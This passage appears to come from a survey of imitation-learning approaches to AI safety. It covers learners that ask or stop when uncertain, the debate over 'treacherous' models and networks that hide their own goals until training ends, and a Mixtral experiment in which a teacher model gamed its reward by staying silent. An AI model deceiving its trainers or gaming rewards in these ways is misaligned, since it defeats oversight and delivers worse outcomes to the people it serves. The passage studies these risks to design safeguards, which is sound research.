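Taylor and colleagues retell a parable that shows why this could help. An army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. The photographers had taken the Soviet pictures on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A learner that kept both hypotheses, "type of tank" and "brightness", would correctly classify a Soviet tank in sunshine but flag a Soviet tank under cloud for labelling, and that one label would rule out brightness.

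Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N deterministic hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. If one of the hypotheses is right, the learner never gives a wrong answer. But with a million hypotheses, it may have to ask 999,999 questions. A learner that followed the majority, and found out the right answer each time, would make at most 19 mistakes. In the worst case, the first learner therefore asks more than 50,000 questions for each mistake it avoids. Taylor and colleagues want this kind of certainty despite the number of questions, because methods that are right 95% of the time are inadequate where a single error could be disastrous.

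Cohen and colleagues' 2021 online imitator extends the idea to demonstrators who vary their choices. It also drops the assumption that the task can restart after a mistake, which fails for a driver with only one car. In their restaurant example, the imitator's remaining plausible models at step 1,000 assigned five different probabilities, from 0.11 to 0.44, to one recommendation for one client. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, and the probability left unassigned as a result added to its chance of asking the demonstrator.

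The method works only as long as the true model stays among the plausible ones. In the restaurant example, if all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance that the imitator ever drops the true one is at most about five in a billion. The guarantee on the number of questions is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this guarantee but never stop asking, and would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. In the restaurant example, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the imitator asked about 487 times.

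### How many questions are too many

Christiano doubted that the number of questions would be manageable. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of the paper, he described a case with N models of a person, one of them correct, and N decisions. At almost every decision, one wrong model predicts the wrong action and all the others predict the right one. At one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model predicts the right one. The imitator therefore always sees one model differ from the other N − 1. Following the majority would eventually lead to the catastrophe, so the imitator has to ask at all N decisions. For a detailed model of a person, N could be astronomically large.

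Cohen thought the case preposterous in practice, because most wrong models of a person are badly wrong. If each paragraph the person writes rules out half of the remaining wrong models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of N. The wrong models left after this stage, which the participants called treacherous, predict the person correctly until some later moment and then predict something harmful. The number of further questions depends on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the correct model.

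Much of the discussion was about that ratio. These learners give more weight to models with shorter programs. Christiano argued that if treacherous models could be 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ of them to rule out. Cohen guessed that they would be longer, since a treacherous model has to work out both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, so a short treacherous program might work out a compressed description of the person and run it. Another participant sketched an algorithm that needs far fewer questions, but only if the person always makes the same choice in the same situation and someone can put a limit on the weight of the treacherous models. The number of questions it needs still grows with the same ratio.

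No experiment has answered the argument yet. The 487 questions in the restaurant example don't settle it because the half-million models differed only in twelve fixed probabilities, and none was treacherous.

### Learners that stop

A learner that cannot ask for help can still stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a clone that moves to an environment where its actions have different effects, such as a car trained on dry roads that meets ice. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the old environment, but its recordings of the same expert in the new one show only the situations, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering commands.

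Their method for deterministic policies has four steps:

1. Find all the policies that agree with every recorded action in the old environment.
2. Choose one of them to do the driving.
3. Use the footage from the new environment to choose a small set of the other policies as "validators".
4. Drive until any validator would choose a different action, then stop.

On dry roads, the policies that fit the recordings nearly always agree. On an icy bend, one might brake early and another might turn as usual. The recordings can't show which is right, so the car stops. But a large class of policies contains some that disagree almost everywhere, and a car that consulted all of them would never move. Goel and colleagues prove that it is enough to consult small sets of policies, called validators. If the learner may stop too late on 5% of the footage, on average, for any one of the competing policies,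 it can draw validators in sets of at most 20, however many policies fit the recordings.

The theorem limits how often the clone stops in the old environment and how much extra cost it incurs in the new one before stopping. Both limits shrink with the square root of the number of recordings. For policies that look up one of 10 actions for each of 1,000 situations, about 350 million recordings from each environment are enough to guarantee that the clone stops in at most 10% of runs in the old environment and that its average extra cost in the new one is at most 10% of the maximum. Far fewer may be enough. Because the limit on extra cost is again an average, the guarantee allows rare disasters. It also ignores anything that happens after the clone stops, such as a crash caused by a car halting in the fast lane of a motorway.

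| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what it knows | No wrong answers and a limited number of questions | One hypothesis is right, and a person gives correct answers on request |
| Online imitation | Events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting stay unlikely | The true model of the demonstrator is on the list, and the demonstrator stays on call |
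| Selective imitation | Few stops in the old environment and little extra cost in the new one before stopping | The expert's policy is on the list, footage of the expert in the new environment exists, and stopping is safe |

Goel and colleagues extend their result to experts whose policy isn't on the list, but the guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows. In the discussion of online imitation, Christiano raised a related worry that if many systems rely on the same method, they may all stop and wait for help at the same moment.

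### Whether a good imitator could cause a catastrophe

Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator of humans wouldn't cause human extinction, because no human has. If they are right, such an imitator may not need to ask or stop to avoid the very worst outcomes. Most of the objections they answer in their 2025 article in *AI Magazine* describe ways a system could predict people well and still act unlike them.

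David Krueger objects that "does the task optimally" might be a shorter description of recordings of people doing a task well than "does the task as a human would". A learner that adopted the shorter description would act optimally in a similar situation, which might involve seizing every resource that could help. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in three particular ones is more complex than a model that predicts human behaviour throughout. They add that even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of the result.

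In Christiano's version, the hypothesis is that distant intelligent beings broadcast the data and at some point choose to broadcast something false. A predictor that gave this hypothesis enough weight would repeat the false data as its own action. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must choose which world to imitate from some range of possible worlds, so a hypothesis that draws from the same range directly would explain the data equally well and be simpler. The disagreement is again about how much weight treacherous models get. A learner that asks for help when its models disagree would not require such a precise estimate of that weight.

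Another objection comes from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems that develop their own goals during training. Part of a network might pursue such a goal and predict people accurately only so that training leaves it unchanged, then act differently after training. Log loss can't distinguish this network from one without such a goal, since both make the same predictions on the recordings.

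Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, a part of a network that exists only because it improves predictions has no reason to model a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, let alone to plan for it. Second, during training some other part must already work out what a human would do, and the scheming part merely passes the answer on. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should convert its parameters to something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning and claimed only that such deception might happen.

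These replies make the objections less plausible, but they are arguments about what training tends to produce, and neither side measured anything. The case for safety is strongest for a system that only imitates. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from systems that plan over the long term to maximise reward.

### Maximising a reward while staying close to an imitator

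Many language models fall between those two categories. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score on some reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the behaviour human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it may not. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy π from the original imitator β:

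$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{run})}{\beta(\text{run})}\right]$$

It is large if the new policy often does things that the imitator would almost never do, and infinite if the new policy does something the imitator gives zero probability. If the imitator were a perfect copy of the demonstrator, this would be a strong safeguard.

The guarantee is much weaker when the clone is only an approximate copy of the driver. Suppose the driver never swerves onto the pavement, but the clone does so with probability 0.001. Log loss barely penalises this error. A new policy that matches the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the driver.

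The main theorem makes this problem look worse. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable model and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. Any model of the demonstrator can be changed so that it maximises reward once some simple event first happens. The recordings fit both versions equally well because they don't include the event, and the changed version is only slightly longer. If the change took 20 bits (a real one would probably take more), the changed models would have about a millionth of the weight of the originals. A policy that imitated people until the event and maximised reward for ever after would then have a total divergence of at most about 14, however long it ran. More recordings hardly help, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly as recordings are added.

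Limiting other measures of closeness gives less protection still. Even with a perfect imitator, if engineers limit the total variation distance to 0.01, the new policy can copy the demonstrator 99% of the time and do whatever earns the most reward in the remaining 1%.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student. A second system, which started from the same model, played the teacher and was rewarded when the student replied positively. A program scored the replies from 0 to 1, with an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

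With the budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the teacher received a reward of 0.5 each time. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more silent turns into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has been silent for a while, the original model predicts more silence. With the budget of 10, the teacher did the same, but less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the budget-20 teacher's 89% of the time and better than the budget-10 teacher's 85% of the time.

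A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was a simple strategy that happened to score well, whereas the theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they maximise the reward. Also, no real network is an ideal predictor.

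The result is also relevant to Krueger's objection. In an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal imitator must assign a small probability to simple behaviour that no human would choose. That behaviour stays rare when the imitator acts by itself, but a system that maximises reward on top of the imitator can seek it out. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators therefore doesn't apply to such a system.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious online imitator as the starting point instead. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy that stays close to it is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and if the demonstrator would never do something, the policy can't do it either. The policy must sometimes decline to act and leave the choice to a person. Nobody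 has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.
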